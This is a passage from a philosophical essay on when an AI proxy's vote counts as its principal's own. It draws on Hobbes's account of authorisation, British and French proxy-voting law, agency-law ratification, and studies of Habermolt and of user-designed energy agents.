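Opting in also isn't always a free choice. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* acknowledges that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people into a mode. If the settings page calls the trustee option "smart protection" and the delegate option "basic", Ana's click on the first is weak evidence that she wants her proxy to overrule her. A sentence in her own words describing a case where it should overrule her would be much stronger evidence.

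### Ana's interests and option C

Ana has not bound herself. She has only told her proxy that no company should overrule her, and that applies to the company behind the proxy as much as to the one behind her trading assistant. If the proxy voted for C, it would overrule her on whether software may overrule her. Its vote would also help impose refusals on every other user of the assistant, even though her losses are no reason to protect them.

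The case for C depends on the proxy's scores, which may reflect a cautious default more than anything about Ana. One way to check is to have the model score the options again for an invented user who is just like Ana except that her trades make money. If C still wins by a similar margin, Ana's losses had little effect on the result.

If C passes that test and the losses count in its favour, the proxy should show her the figures before the vote and explain what C would have prevented. It should also look for a way to protect her that doesn't depend on the ballot. For example, if her broker lets customers set a monthly loss limit, she could have most of the benefit of C tomorrow, whatever the other users decide. If she sees all this and still chooses A, the proxy should vote for A.

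It would be different if she had written in January, "If I lose more than $2,000 in three months, vote for whatever makes the assistant stop me, even if I complain." She has lost $3,000 in the last three months, so the proxy should then vote for C even if she tells it that morning to vote for A, because she named these circumstances in advance and accepted that she might object when they arose.

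## What makes a proxy's vote the person's own?

If Ana had written that clause in January, her proxy's vote for option C would clearly be hers in one sense, because she would have authorized the proxy to cast it. But she would disagree with the vote, and it would be wrong to list her as a supporter of C. "Her vote" can mean a vote that counts as hers or a vote that expresses what she approves of, and a proxy's vote can be either one without being the other.

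### Attribution and endorsement

Attributing an act to someone means treating it as theirs when determining its effects. When a broker buys shares on Ana's authority, the purchase is attributed to her, so she owes the price. A vote has different effects, because the result binds everyone, including people who voted the other way or did not vote. Attributing a vote to Ana means counting it in her name and treating her one vote as used, so that she cannot cast another.

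Endorsement is the principal's approval of the content of a decision. Ana endorses a vote for B if she has thought about B, at least briefly, and favours it. A shareholder who signs a proxy card without marking any boxes may help to elect a director she has never heard of. That vote counts as hers, but she hasn't endorsed the director. Conversely, a foreign resident may follow an election closely and favour one candidate but have no vote.

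There are at least four accounts of what makes a proxy's vote Ana's:

- **Authorisation:** she gave the proxy the power to cast it.
- **Match:** she would have cast the same vote herself.
- **Continuing control:** she could have stopped or changed it.
- **Service:** it served her interests.

### Hobbes on authors and actors

The best-known version of the authorisation account comes from chapter 16 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Just as an owner has a right to possess goods, an "author" has a right to do some action, and Hobbes calls that right authority. An "actor" is someone who speaks or acts by another person's authority. An agreement the actor makes with that authority binds the author "no lesse than if he had made it himselfe".

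Hobbes took the word "actor" from the theatre and applied it to attorneys and deputies as well as stage players. His account requires only that the actor stay within the commission, not that the actor resemble the author or guess correctly what the author would have done. An agreement binds the author as far as the commission goes, "but no farther", and anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the actor's authority does so at their own risk. So if Ana authorised her proxy to vote on the trading assistant's rules and it also voted to raise her fees, the vote on fees would not be hers.

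Hobbes says that an agreement made under false authority binds only the actor. That works for a human impostor, but nobody can sue software, so the responsibility would have to fall on whoever deployed it.

Hobbes allowed that a church, a hospital or a bridge could have a representative, but denied that it could be an author, because it cannot give anyone authority. He did not discuss the reverse case, in which a person is the author and a thing is the representative. But on his account the author alone owns the act, which doesn't obviously require the representative to have a mind. If software is just Ana's instrument, as the law treats it, the vote is hers for a simpler reason, much as an email is hers if she schedules it to go out while she is asleep.

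Hobbes used the idea of authorisation to defend a far more drastic conclusion, that subjects who authorise a sovereign without limits own everything the sovereign does, even if they voted against him. He holds that a man killed by the sovereign for trying to depose him is the author of his own punishment, though nobody would infer that the man approved of it. Whatever one thinks of Hobbes's politics, the example shows how far attribution can go without endorsement.

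### Match, control and service

The match account naturally appeals to people who build predictive proxies. If voting is meant to register Ana's view, and the count registers exactly that view, it may seem unimportant who entered it. Substituted judgment and Jarrett and colleagues' definition of a digital representative both measure representatives by how well they match the person, but neither includes the claim that a match is enough to make an act the person's own.

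Continuing control matters to people who see voting as a check on power. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that democratic control lets citizens hold those who act on their behalf to account and steer the institutions that serve them. Someone who extended this idea to proxies would say that a vote is the person's own only if they can see what their proxy is about to do and prevent it.

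Burke would naturally support the service account, since he thought Bristol's members represented Birmingham, where nobody had voted for them. A German proposal to give children the vote from birth also seems to support it. In *Ist ein Wahlrecht ab Geburt rechtlich möglich?* ("Is a right to vote from birth legally possible?"), Adrian defends a model in which children hold the right and their parents exercise it for them up to a certain age. Adrian accepts that most lawyers think this would require a constitutional amendment, but argues that it would respect the principles of electoral law better than excluding all minors does.

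A baby has no political views for a parent to match and cannot authorise or control anyone. If the law appointed parents to vote for their babies, a parent who voted foolishly would still be casting the baby's vote. So if the vote is the baby's, that depends more on the state authorising the parent than on the vote serving the baby's interests. Hobbes says something similar about guardians, who get their authority from whoever has the right to govern the child.

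### Three votes in Ana's name

Suppose Ana wants B, and C would serve her interests best. The accounts disagree about the following votes:

- **The stranger:** a company she has never dealt with predicts her choice perfectly and votes for B in her name.
- **The wrong guess:** she has told her proxy to vote as it thinks she would want. It misreads her messages and votes for A.
- **The trustee:** she has told her proxy to do what it judges best for her, even if she disagrees. It knows that she wants B and votes for C.

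| Is the vote Ana's? | Stranger votes for B | Authorised proxy wrongly votes for A | Authorised trustee votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Match | Yes | No | No |
| Continuing control | No | If she had a real chance to stop it | If she had a real chance to stop it |
| Service | No | No | Yes |

The stranger is a serious problem for the match account. If ten companies each correctly predicted that Ana would vote for B and each entered that vote for her, all ten votes would match, but she has only one vote, and the match doesn't determine which of the ten is hers. If she then came to vote for B herself and found that someone had already used her vote, she would have lost something even though the count was the same.

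People treat other personal decisions the same way. Even if Ben knows that Ana would agree to marry him, they aren't engaged until he asks and she says yes. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, argue that the law should treat making a digital duplicate of someone without permission as a form of identity theft. They draw on a set of ethical conditions for duplicates. The first is consent, and none makes an exception for accurate copies. A duplicate also needs separate permission to vote, since Ana might let a company build one only to draft her emails.

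The match account is also unworkable when a proxy guesses wrong. If a mistaken prediction meant that the vote was not Ana's, the organisers could not tell which proxy votes to count without asking every principal, which would leave little need for proxies. After a close result, people on the losing side could also claim that their proxies had guessed wrong. The organisers can check an authorisation before the count, because it is a record of something Ana did.

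If Ana had instead told the proxy to vote for B and it had voted for A, the vote would fall outside its commission on Hobbes's account and wouldn't be hers. But the organisers may have seen only that she had registered the proxy, not what she told it. American agency law protects people in their position more than Hobbes does. It can bind a principal to an unauthorised act if the principal's own conduct gave others good reason to think the agent had authority. The organisers could reasonably count the vote and leave Ana to complain to the company behind the proxy.

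The trustee's vote for C is the most uncomfortable case, because the proxy knows that Ana disagrees. On the authorisation account, the vote is still hers as long as she gave the proxy the power to overrule her. On the service account, it is hers because it serves her interests, but by that test the vote would also be hers if a well-meaning neighbour took her ballot and voted for C without asking. A ballot that Ana filled in by hand for A, against her own interests, would fail the test, although nobody would doubt that the vote was hers.

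The trustee is troubling partly because Ana lacks control over its vote. A proxy that tells her on Monday how it will vote on Friday, and obeys if she objects, leaves her much better off than one that reports afterwards. But control is not enough to make a vote hers. Suppose a company she has never dealt with emails her, "We will vote for B in your name tomorrow unless you click here." Ana can stop the vote, but ignoring the email doesn't authorize the company to cast it. Control is also not necessary. If she tells her proxy to vote for B and then boards a flight with no internet connection, the vote is still hers although she can no longer stop it.

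Authorisation therefore best explains what makes a proxy's vote the person's own, and control mainly determines how long an authorisation lasts. Ana can reasonably want what the other two accounts describe and complain if her proxy doesn't provide it, but the vote counts as hers either way.

### What authorisation leaves out

Pitkin objected that Hobbes's account has no standard for how a representative must act. On that account, someone either has authority or lacks it, so nobody with authority can represent people badly. The representative gains the freedom to act, and the people represented have to accept the consequences. An authorised proxy that tossed a coin would represent Ana as fully as one that had studied her messages.

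Hobbes gives part of the answer when he says that people who limit their representative own only the acts they commissioned. Ana could limit her proxy to votes it can trace to something she has said, which would put a vote by coin toss outside its commission. But this works only if she writes the limit and somebody can check it, and Hobbes's account applies just as well if she writes none. Pitkin is right that authorisation is not a full account of representation. It can still be the right account of which votes to count, provided the proxy's duties come from elsewhere, such as its mandate or a legal duty of loyalty on the company.

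Another objection is that authorisation can make people responsible for acts they had no part in. Suppose Ana tells her proxy to vote for a candidate for the council that represents the assistant's users, and on the day of the vote the candidate withdraws or turns out to be a fraud. Her instructions don't cover this, so the proxy has to choose, and she has to answer for the result. Telling it to do nothing in such cases doesn't completely solve the problem, because people can also be to blame for failing to act.

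The problem is more serious outside voting. An employer could encourage staff to send avatars to meetings in their place, knowing that it could blame the employee if an avatar made a damaging promise. When software causes harm, people look for a person to hold responsible, and the person the software represents is the obvious choice. Calling the avatar an assistant rather than a stand-in wouldn't help the employee much, because people who employ assistants are generally responsible for what those assistants do at work.

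One reply is that people already accept this risk with human agents, because otherwise nobody could act for them in their absence. A person may also have to bear the consequences of an act without being to blame for it. If Ana chose a reputable proxy and gave it clear instructions, she may have to live with its mistake, but others have little reason to think worse of her. An employee who accepts an avatar for fear of losing her job has hardly authorised it freely, so her employer should bear the consequences of the avatar's actions.

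A secret ballot limits the risk further because nobody learns how Ana's proxy voted. Voters also do not pay damages for their choices. The objection is stronger where votes are public, as they are in many online organisations, because a bad vote could damage her reputation. This is a good reason to keep authorisations narrow and easy to cancel, but it doesn't show that authorised votes belong to someone else.

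### Voting for others in public elections

Election law is useful evidence because legislators have had to decide when one person may cast another's vote. Britain and France both allow proxy voting, on conditions that fit the authorisation account well.

In Britain, the *Representation of the People Act 2000* lets a voter appoint one proxy at a time for parliamentary elections. The proxy must be willing, on an electoral register and at least 18 (16 for local elections in Scotland and Wales). Software cannot meet these conditions. The voter can cancel the appointment by notifying the registration officer. According to Erskine May's *Postal and proxy voting*, a voter who has appointed a proxy may still vote in person if they ask for a ballot paper before the polling station has issued one to the proxy.

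The paragraph of the Act that governs these appointments does not specify how the proxy should vote. The government's guidance, *Voting as a proxy for someone else*, says that proxies should find out beforehand which candidate the person wants. Hinckley & Bosworth Borough Council's stricter guidance, *Voting at the polling station, by post and by proxy*, says that the voter must be able to communicate a choice and that the proxy must not make assumptions. It describes breaking these rules as electoral fraud. So officials expect a delegate who follows stated wishes. A proxy that predicted Ana's vote from her messages would be making the kind of assumption the council warns against, even if the prediction was correct.

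French law describes proxy voting in similar terms. In the Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Instruction relative au vote par procuration* (2026), a voter entrusts "l'expression de son vote" (the expression of their vote) to another voter. This wording suggests that the voter has already decided and the proxy only conveys the decision. But the proxy chooses a ballot paper in a private booth, where nobody can check the choice. The voter can cancel the appointment at any time and can still vote in person unless the proxy has already voted, in which case the proxy's choice stands.

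Since November 2025, French voters with a certified digital identity have been able to appoint a proxy entirely online. The proxy must still be a voter, and can usually hold only one appointment made in France. Britain lets a proxy vote on behalf of at most two people, or four if at least two of them are registered to vote from abroad. These limits stop anyone from collecting votes in bulk, as a company running thousands of AI proxies would.

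Under British and French rules, Ana could not bind herself as she did in the January clause. A voter who regretted giving a proxy strict orders could cancel the appointment or vote in person before the proxy did. Voters who appoint a proxy cannot give up the power to take their vote back before it is cast.

Other countries are stricter. An amendment to Germany's federal election rules, published by Landkreis Göppingen (2017), requires officials to remind voters that they may vote only once and only in person. Germans can vote by post, so "in person" here means that voters must cast their votes themselves, wherever they do it. Proxy voting is an exception even in France, where the interior minister's reply in the Assemblée nationale's *vote par procuration* (2006) calls it a departure from the constitutional principles of a secret and personal vote. A later report to the Assemblée nationale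 makes much the same criticism while favouring postal voting.

The law is strictest about people who did not choose their own representative. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets others make many decisions for adults in England and Wales who lack the capacity to make them, including decisions about medical treatment and property. Section 29 makes an exception for voting: "Nothing in this Act permits" anyone to decide another person's vote in a public election or referendum. This limits only the powers created by the Act, so it does not affect proxies whom voters appoint for themselves.

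Section 27 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes similar exceptions for consenting to marriage, sexual relations and a child's adoption. An attorney who may sell a woman's house in her best interests still cannot make these decisions for her or vote on her behalf in a parliamentary election, however well the attorney knows what she would have wanted and however good the decision would be for her.

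She still has the vote. Mental Health Law Online's *Electoral Administration Act 2006* quotes a provision that abolished the common-law rule under which a person's mental state could make them legally incapable of voting. But if she cannot communicate a choice, the law leaves her vote unused rather than letting somebody else decide it for her.

France reached a similar position in 2019, when adults under full guardianship regained the vote. A proposal to the Assemblée nationale said that protected adults exercise this right personally, and that the person in charge of their protection cannot represent them. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un résident d'Ehpad déficient peut-il voter* confirms that they now vote personally. They can appoint a proxy, but not their professional guardian or their care home's staff. Breaking this rule can lead to two years in prison and a fine of €15,000. The law thus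 excludes some people who may know the voter's interests best, presumably because they are also well placed to pressure the voter.

Legislators wrote these rules partly to prevent fraud, bribery and intimidation, so the rules are imperfect evidence about what makes a vote the person's own. A ban on proxies may only mean that they are hard to police. Still, where Britain and France allow proxies, the voter must appoint them. Neither country lets a stranger vote for someone based on a good prediction of their choice, or lets a guardian do so for the person's own good.

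Company law restricts proxies less, and one person can hold them for thousands of shareholders. A shareholder can sell her vote along with her shares, whereas a citizen may not sell a vote in a public election. Ana's vote on the trading assistant isn't a shareholder vote, and it isn't part of an election for public office or a public referendum either, so section 29 does not apply and the organisers can decide whether to accept proxies. If their rules require users to vote in person, a vote by her proxy won't count, however carefully she authorised it. The proxy's vote is therefore Ana's own only if she has authorised it and the organisers accept it.

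### Lazar and Manuali's case against AI voters

Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They doubt that current models can reliably track what a person thinks, but their main objections would apply even to an accurate proxy. They concede that AI proxies might represent people more faithfully than politicians do, with no more effort from citizens, and that the idea is worth testing.

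Lazar and Manuali object partly on behalf of the losers. People accept defeat more readily when they can see that the procedure was fair, and nobody can inspect how a language model reaches a decision. This is a strong argument against a model that combines everyone's opinions into one verdict, but a weaker one against proxies that each cast a ballot, because officials can still count the ballots by simple majority, which Lazar and Manuali regard as transparent. The losers cannot inspect the reasons behind each ballot, but that is also true when humans vote. They would have a fair complaint if one company's model had cast a large share of the votes, or if campaigners had found a way to manipulate it.

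A second concern is that proxies would make collective decisions worse. Lazar and Manuali ask what would happen to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting. If 101 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all their proxies copy the answer of one model that has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Proxies that follow their principals' own instructions would keep much more of that independence. But Lazar and Manuali think people contribute by taking part, for example by bringing out facts in an argument or making proposals nobody had thought of, and instructions can't replace that.

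Lazar and Manuali also object that voters cannot develop civic virtue by leaving politics to software, or come to see an issue from an opponent's side if they never meet one. They accept that a proxy could avoid treating Ana's views as fixed if it kept asking her for her latest ones. It still wouldn't give her the experience of changing her mind in an argument with another user.

The best reply is that elections have never required any of this. A citizen who talks to nobody and votes from habit casts a valid vote. Someone who would otherwise ignore 400 small ballots loses little civic participation by delegating them, and might spend the time saved on one that matters to her. But this reply works only for individual cases. If most people delegated most of their votes, a country could have high turnout and very little public debate, and each voter's authorisation would not fix that.

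Lazar and Manuali also treat elections as the way citizens authorise those who hold power over them. If Ana used a proxy in a parliamentary election, she would therefore authorise the proxy, and the proxy would authorise the government in her name. Hobbes's account allows this, provided her commission covers it. But Ana might never have formed an opinion of the government, so it could not take her vote as a sign of her approval.

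Lazar and Manuali think equality and authorisation matter much more when the state uses its coercive power than when people are choosing rules for chatbots, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. Ana's ballot is closer to choosing rules for a chatbot, although it affects her money. Their case is therefore much weaker for her ballot than for parliamentary elections, where it is persuasive.

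### Does the choice of trustee or delegate settle ownership?

A trustee or a delegate can cast a vote that counts as Ana's, but only with her authority. The choice between them affects whether a vote counts as hers only by setting the limits of that authority. A trustee that deliberately voted for C for her own good would be acting within its powers, but a delegate that did so would be exceeding them.

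Whether a person endorses a proxy's vote depends on whether she has judged the matter herself, not on whether the proxy is a trustee or a delegate. If Ana considers the options and tells her delegate to vote for B, she endorses the vote. If she has never thought about it and the delegate correctly predicts that she would choose B, she has not endorsed the vote yet. If a trustee votes for B on its own judgment, and Ana has already considered B and decided in favour of it, she does endorse the vote.

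By appointing a trustee, Ana endorses the arrangement, and she may have excellent reasons for it. She can do so without approving of each decision the trustee makes, particularly one she hasn't heard about. A defender of trustees could object that the appointment endorses everything the trustee does. But a diner who asks the waiter to choose for her has agreed to pay for whatever arrives, without having decided that she likes the fish.

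Endorsement can still cover a vote she has never seen if she has already made the judgment it depends on. Suppose she has thought about refusals and decided to oppose all of them, and the only question on next month's ballot is whether to add one. A proxy that votes against it applies that decision. The more the proxy has to add, by choosing between her values or guessing how she would see a new fact, the less of the vote she has endorsed. Her remark in January probably covers a vote against C, but it doesn't cover a choice between A and B.

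Human voters often endorse very little. Someone can cast a valid vote by ticking the first name on the ballot, and officials count it without asking whether the voter approves of the candidate. It would be unfair to demand more of Ana's proxy before counting its vote. But officials can't tell which human voters ticked a name without thinking, whereas a proxy's records could show whether its principal ever considered the question. An organisation that has those records and still describes every proxy vote as a person's approval is making a claim it could have checked.

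The clause Ana might have written in January gives authority to her proxy and also expresses her own judgment. If the organisers accept such commitments, they can fairly count her proxy's vote for C. They could also say that she approved of that vote in January, but not that she approves of it today.

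## Does the chance to check and correct a proxy amount to approval?

Ana can also approve of a vote after her proxy has cast it. A proxy that acts alone, reports what it did and invites corrections gives her that opportunity every time. But if she never corrects anything, that may not mean she approves. When courts decide whether someone has approved an act after the fact, they usually require more than an opportunity to object.

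### Ratification

Ratification is the term in agency law for approval after the act. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2018) defines it as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Ratification matters mainly when the agent had no authority. If Ana's proxy exceeded its commission by voting to raise her fees, she could make that vote hers by ratifying it. But the legal test is useful for authorised votes too, because endorsement needs real approval and the test sets out in detail what real approval after the fact involves.

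DeMott, the principal drafter of the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, explains in *Ratification* that the law demands more of approval given afterwards than of authority given beforehand. A principal can authorise an agent in general terms without knowing the details of any deal, but to ratify what the agent did, she must know all the material facts and approve of something specific. So "vote for me this month" can be a valid authorisation, while "whatever you did last month is fine" is probably not a valid ratification. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* (2025) requires a "conscious and affirmative decision to approve".

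DeMott describes a man whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. A fund for the victims of dishonest lawyers paid the man $25,000, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping the payment. The court did not accept that he had clearly done so, because nothing in the fund's paperwork told him that taking the money would have that effect. By the same reasoning, Ana doesn't ratify her proxy's votes by continuing to pay for the proxy.

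The knowledge requirement has an exception. A principal who approves is bound if she knows that she lacks the facts, or if she ignores a warning sign that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. In Ikuta's example, a principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves its purchase without inspecting it. She takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. In the case itself, a marketing company knew that its agent advertised by text message, but not that the agent was breaking the law. The court held that texting was too commonplace to be a warning sign. Similarly, merely knowing that she has a proxy would not warn Ana that it had misread her.

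### When silence counts

According to DeMott, a principal does not agree to a deal just by learning all the facts and saying nothing. Courts infer agreement from silence only when other facts support that inference. For example, the principal's past dealings with the same people may have led them to expect any objection to be voiced, or the principal may have kept the benefits of the deal. The Colorado case *King v. Rea* adds that the circumstances must be such that people in that position would naturally act. The UNC School of Government's *Agency*, a North Carolina jury instruction, treats silence as ratification when the principal is waiting to see whether the deal will be profitable.

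Lawyers disagree about how to treat a principal who doesn't answer when asked directly to approve an act. In Germany, two weeks of silence after such a request counts as a refusal. DeMott notes that an early version of a set of European contract principles treated silence as ratification, but that a later version reversed this.

Suppose Ana's proxy emails her, "I voted for B on your trading assistant's rules," and she never opens the message. She doesn't know about the vote, so her silence doesn't show whether she approves of it. If she had instead read the subject line "Your proxy may have misrepresented you" and deleted the email, the warning would make up for what she doesn't know. But she would still have to approve of the vote, and deleting an email is weak evidence that she did. Her silence would be stronger evidence if she had spent the past year objecting promptly to votes she disliked.

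The other grounds for reading silence as agreement work badly for votes. Ana can't return the benefits of a vote, because she lives under the winning option whether or not she approves of it. DeMott compares the right to ratify to a financial option, since the principal can wait to see how a deal turns out before deciding. If people could ratify their proxies' unauthorised votes after the count, they would accept or disown those votes depending on whether they liked the result. The organisers would therefore have to set a deadline for ratifying before the count, and the proxy would have to report to Ana early enough for her to meet it.

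*The Logic of Ratification (from Justinian to Elon Musk)* (Tallarita, 2025) describes ratification as delegation that survives a misstep because someone with superior authority cures it. Ana has that authority over her proxy, so she could ratify a vote that went beyond her instructions. She could not ratify one that broke the rules of the ballot, because she has no authority over the organisers.

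A person can ratify her AI proxy's votes without endorsing them. If the proxy showed her a list of 400 votes and she clicked "approve all, unread", the law might well hold her to that approval because she knew she hadn't read the list, but she would still have no opinion about most of the votes.

### How Habermolt works

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents discuss political, social and ethical questions on behalf of their users. When they wrote, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. It works as follows:

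1. The agent chats with its user and saves what it learns about the user's values in a free-text memory, which the user can edit.
2. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user to represent them.
3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences from its memory. Its instructions tell it to begin with a clear claim and never to hedge, but to admit that it has no clear position if the memory gives it nothing to go on.
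4. It can propose a statement for the whole group to agree on, and it ranks all the statements that agents have proposed. The site picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer each one and has a rule for resolving cycles, such as when X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.
5. Once a week, the user gets an email about the agent's recent activity. A language model compares each action the user has not yet reviewed with the memory, and scores the risk that it misrepresents the user. The riskiest action becomes the headline, with a link to a page where the user can edit the text, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it.

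The site recalculates the winner after any edit or new statement. It places a new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent next has a chance to move it, so part of a user's ranking may temporarily reflect neither the user's view nor the agent's. Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent interviews them about the topic first.

The weekly email is a sensible way to use a small amount of attention, but it compares the agent's actions with the same memory that produced them, so it can't reveal errors in that memory. Suppose Ana's January remark objected only to refusals, but her proxy recorded it as "wants assistants to obey". A vote for A would match the proxy's notes, and the email would highlight something else. The email also can't detect a change of mind that she hasn't mentioned.

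### What happened on Habermolt

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Low and colleagues also compared the opinions within each deliberation using cosine similarity, which represents each text as a list of numbers and gives a higher score when two texts are closer in content.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
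|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| From an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with "Technical safety governance is". All but one of those agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory, though their threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

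Agents with longer memories wrote, if anything, slightly more conventional opinions. The correlation between the length of an agent's memory and its opinion's similarity to the others was +0.15. Low and colleagues point out that users whose agents have long memories may be a less varied group.

These results suggest that the agents often fell back on the model default, even though they were instructed to say when they had no basis for an opinion. But the evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users interviewed had chosen the topic, so they may have had stronger or more unusual views about it. Similarity is also an indirect measure, since people who agree should have similar opinions.

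A few users explained what their agent had got wrong. Some thought it had overstated their view, so they changed its description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted it to acknowledge a second position alongside the one it had chosen. Both complaints are to be expected when agents are told not to hedge. One user wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." In 3 of the 12 exchanges of this kind, the user gave up without saving a new version. One of these users had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government.

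A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory, which changes what the agent says in future but not the similar opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. Users have to find and fix those one by one, so an agent that does more for someone takes more work to correct.

### Why so few people corrected their agents

The other 83 users may have been satisfied, they may not have looked, or they may have looked and wrongly trusted what they saw. The rate of correction alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends on three things at once:

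share who correct = share misrepresented × share of those who check × share of those who notice the error

The following invented cases would all produce a rate of 9%, which is about what Habermolt had:

- **Satisfaction:** agents misrepresent 9% of users, all of whom check and notice.
- **Inattention:** agents misrepresent 90% of users, of whom one in ten checks, and everyone who checks notices.
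- **Misplaced trust:** agents misrepresent 45% of users, all of whom check, but only one in five notices.

(The formula leaves out people who edit an opinion because they have changed their minds, which Habermolt does not record separately from corrections.)

Low and Duys, who built the site, think inattention is the likelier explanation. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, they write that nobody bothers to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything, and that getting people to return is at least as hard as representing them. They had designed revision as an afterthought but came to think it mattered most. People might check more often if a vote affected their money, as Ana's does. But most of ExxonMobil's individual investors don't regularly vote, even though they have money at stake.

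Habermolt's method of choosing a winner may also reduce the number of objections. Low and Duys compare it to a popularity contest that favours bland statements. Two language models rated how actionable the winning statements were on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a general direction with no specifics, and their average ratings were 2.2 and 1.5. A user could find nothing to object to in such a statement and still not support any particular policy.

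To separate the explanations, researchers could take a random sample of users who had never corrected anything and ask each to read one of their agent's opinions and say whether they held it. The researchers could also mix in opinions that agents had written for other people. If users accepted those just as readily, their approval of their own agent's work would be very weak evidence that it represented their views.

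### Does helping to design an agent create misplaced trust?

Fell had 12 British participants design agents to represent their views on household energy, and found signs of misplaced trust. Each participant first answered a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed substantially, Fell updated the description using the participant's comments and ran the test again. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered the same questions about five new scenarios.

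Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But on the new questions, some agents took the same side as their principal every time and others almost never did. People sometimes chose the neutral option, but the agents never did, and they gave "strong" answers more often. One question was about slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person was against. Agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed with each other, which are also the questions where a proxy needs the least information about its principal.

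Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen tests that ended well, because Fell revised the agents until they gave better answers. People also tend to accept general descriptions as uniquely true of themselves and to value things they helped make. No participant could see how alike the 12 agents were.

Some participants moved towards their agent's position instead of correcting it. One thought that whether struggling households got cheaper tariffs should depend on when they used electricity. The agent stressed how hard it can be for such households to change their habits, and the participant concluded that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". A good argument may have changed the participant's mind, in which case the participant endorses the agent's answer, or the participant may have deferred to a fluent text. The participant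 has no reason to press a correction button in either case, so the absence of a correction doesn't show which one happened.

The study is only suggestive, because it was small and Fell deliberately used no statistical inference. It had no comparison group whose agents Fell had built without their help, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. People also give different answers to unfamiliar questions from one day to the next, so not every mismatch was an error by the agent. One participant opposed cheaper tariffs during the interview but was neutral about a later proposal that involved them. The agent, which had learned from the earlier correction, opposed the proposal.

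Still, the study is a reason not to treat a principal's satisfaction with her proxy as approval of the proxy's votes. After an hour of correcting her proxy, Ana might sincerely say that it knows her well, and then be surprised by half of what it does next.

### What approval would cost

Suppose Ana faces 400 small votes a week and needs a minute to consider each one. The table compares four ways of involving her. The last row covers the case where only her own vote counts.

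| Design | Her time each week | If she does nothing | Votes she could endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly email, with silence as consent | About a minute | The proxy's votes stand | The one in the headline |
| Confirmation of each vote | 6 hours 40 minutes | No votes | All those she considers |
| Review of 20 random votes | 20 minutes | The proxy's votes stand | The 20 she reviews |
| Digital twin votes first, then she votes | 6 hours 40 minutes, plus any time spent on the debate | No votes | All those she considers |

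Treating a voter's silence as consent requires almost no effort from her, and it provides almost no approval. The votes can still be hers, but only because she authorised the proxy beforehand. If the organisers instead followed the German rule and treated silence as refusal, they would have to discard the votes of everyone who didn't read their email, including those who were happy with their proxies.

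Confirming each vote would meet even the strict test for ratification, as long as Ana knew what she was confirming. It would also turn her proxy into an adviser, since nothing would happen without her. Fell's participants initially wanted this kind of control, but some liked the idea of an agent because they disliked the administration involved in energy decisions. By the two-hundredth confirmation, Ana would probably be clicking without reading, and her clicks would then be little better than silence as evidence of approval.

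Random sampling is the best way to find out how often the proxy is wrong. Habermolt's email can't reveal this because it shows only the action that looks riskiest. But even if Ana agreed with all 20 votes in her sample, the sample is so small that the proxy could still have got about 50 of the week's 400 wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. She would have good reason to keep her proxy, but she would not have endorsed the 380 votes she didn't see. She would also learn more if she wrote down her own choice before seeing the proxy's, so that its reasoning could not sway her.

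Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond* describes a different arrangement for referendums, proposed by the economists Hans Gersbach and César Martinelli. Every citizen would have a digital twin, and the twins would vote first, without legal effect. The authorities would publish the result for public debate. Citizens would then cast their own votes and could change the choice their twin had made. Martinelli argues that this would help most with local questions, which the media increasingly neglect.

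Because the twins' votes have no effect, citizens have nothing to ratify and can hear the arguments before they commit themselves. Whether they endorse the final votes depends on what happens to people who do nothing. If a twin's choice stood unless its citizen changed it, the second round would again treat silence as consent. Martinelli says that humans would make the final decisions, and the NOMIS Foundation's *Trustworthy AI Voting Assistants and Supported Democracy* is even clearer. It describes Gersbach's 2026 to 2031 research project, which will study "voting twice", where the AI only makes a recommendation and citizens cast the definitive vote. The project plans controlled experiments and, where possible, pilots in Swiss referendums.

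The published first round could mislead people. Swissinfo raises the worry that citizens will see no point in voting differently once their twin has decided. If the twins were also as alike as the opinions Habermolt's agents wrote on their own, the first round would partly measure the model's default opinions, and newspapers would report them as the public's view. Another of Gersbach's ideas, Assessment Voting, avoids this by having a random, representative group of citizens, rather than twins, vote first.

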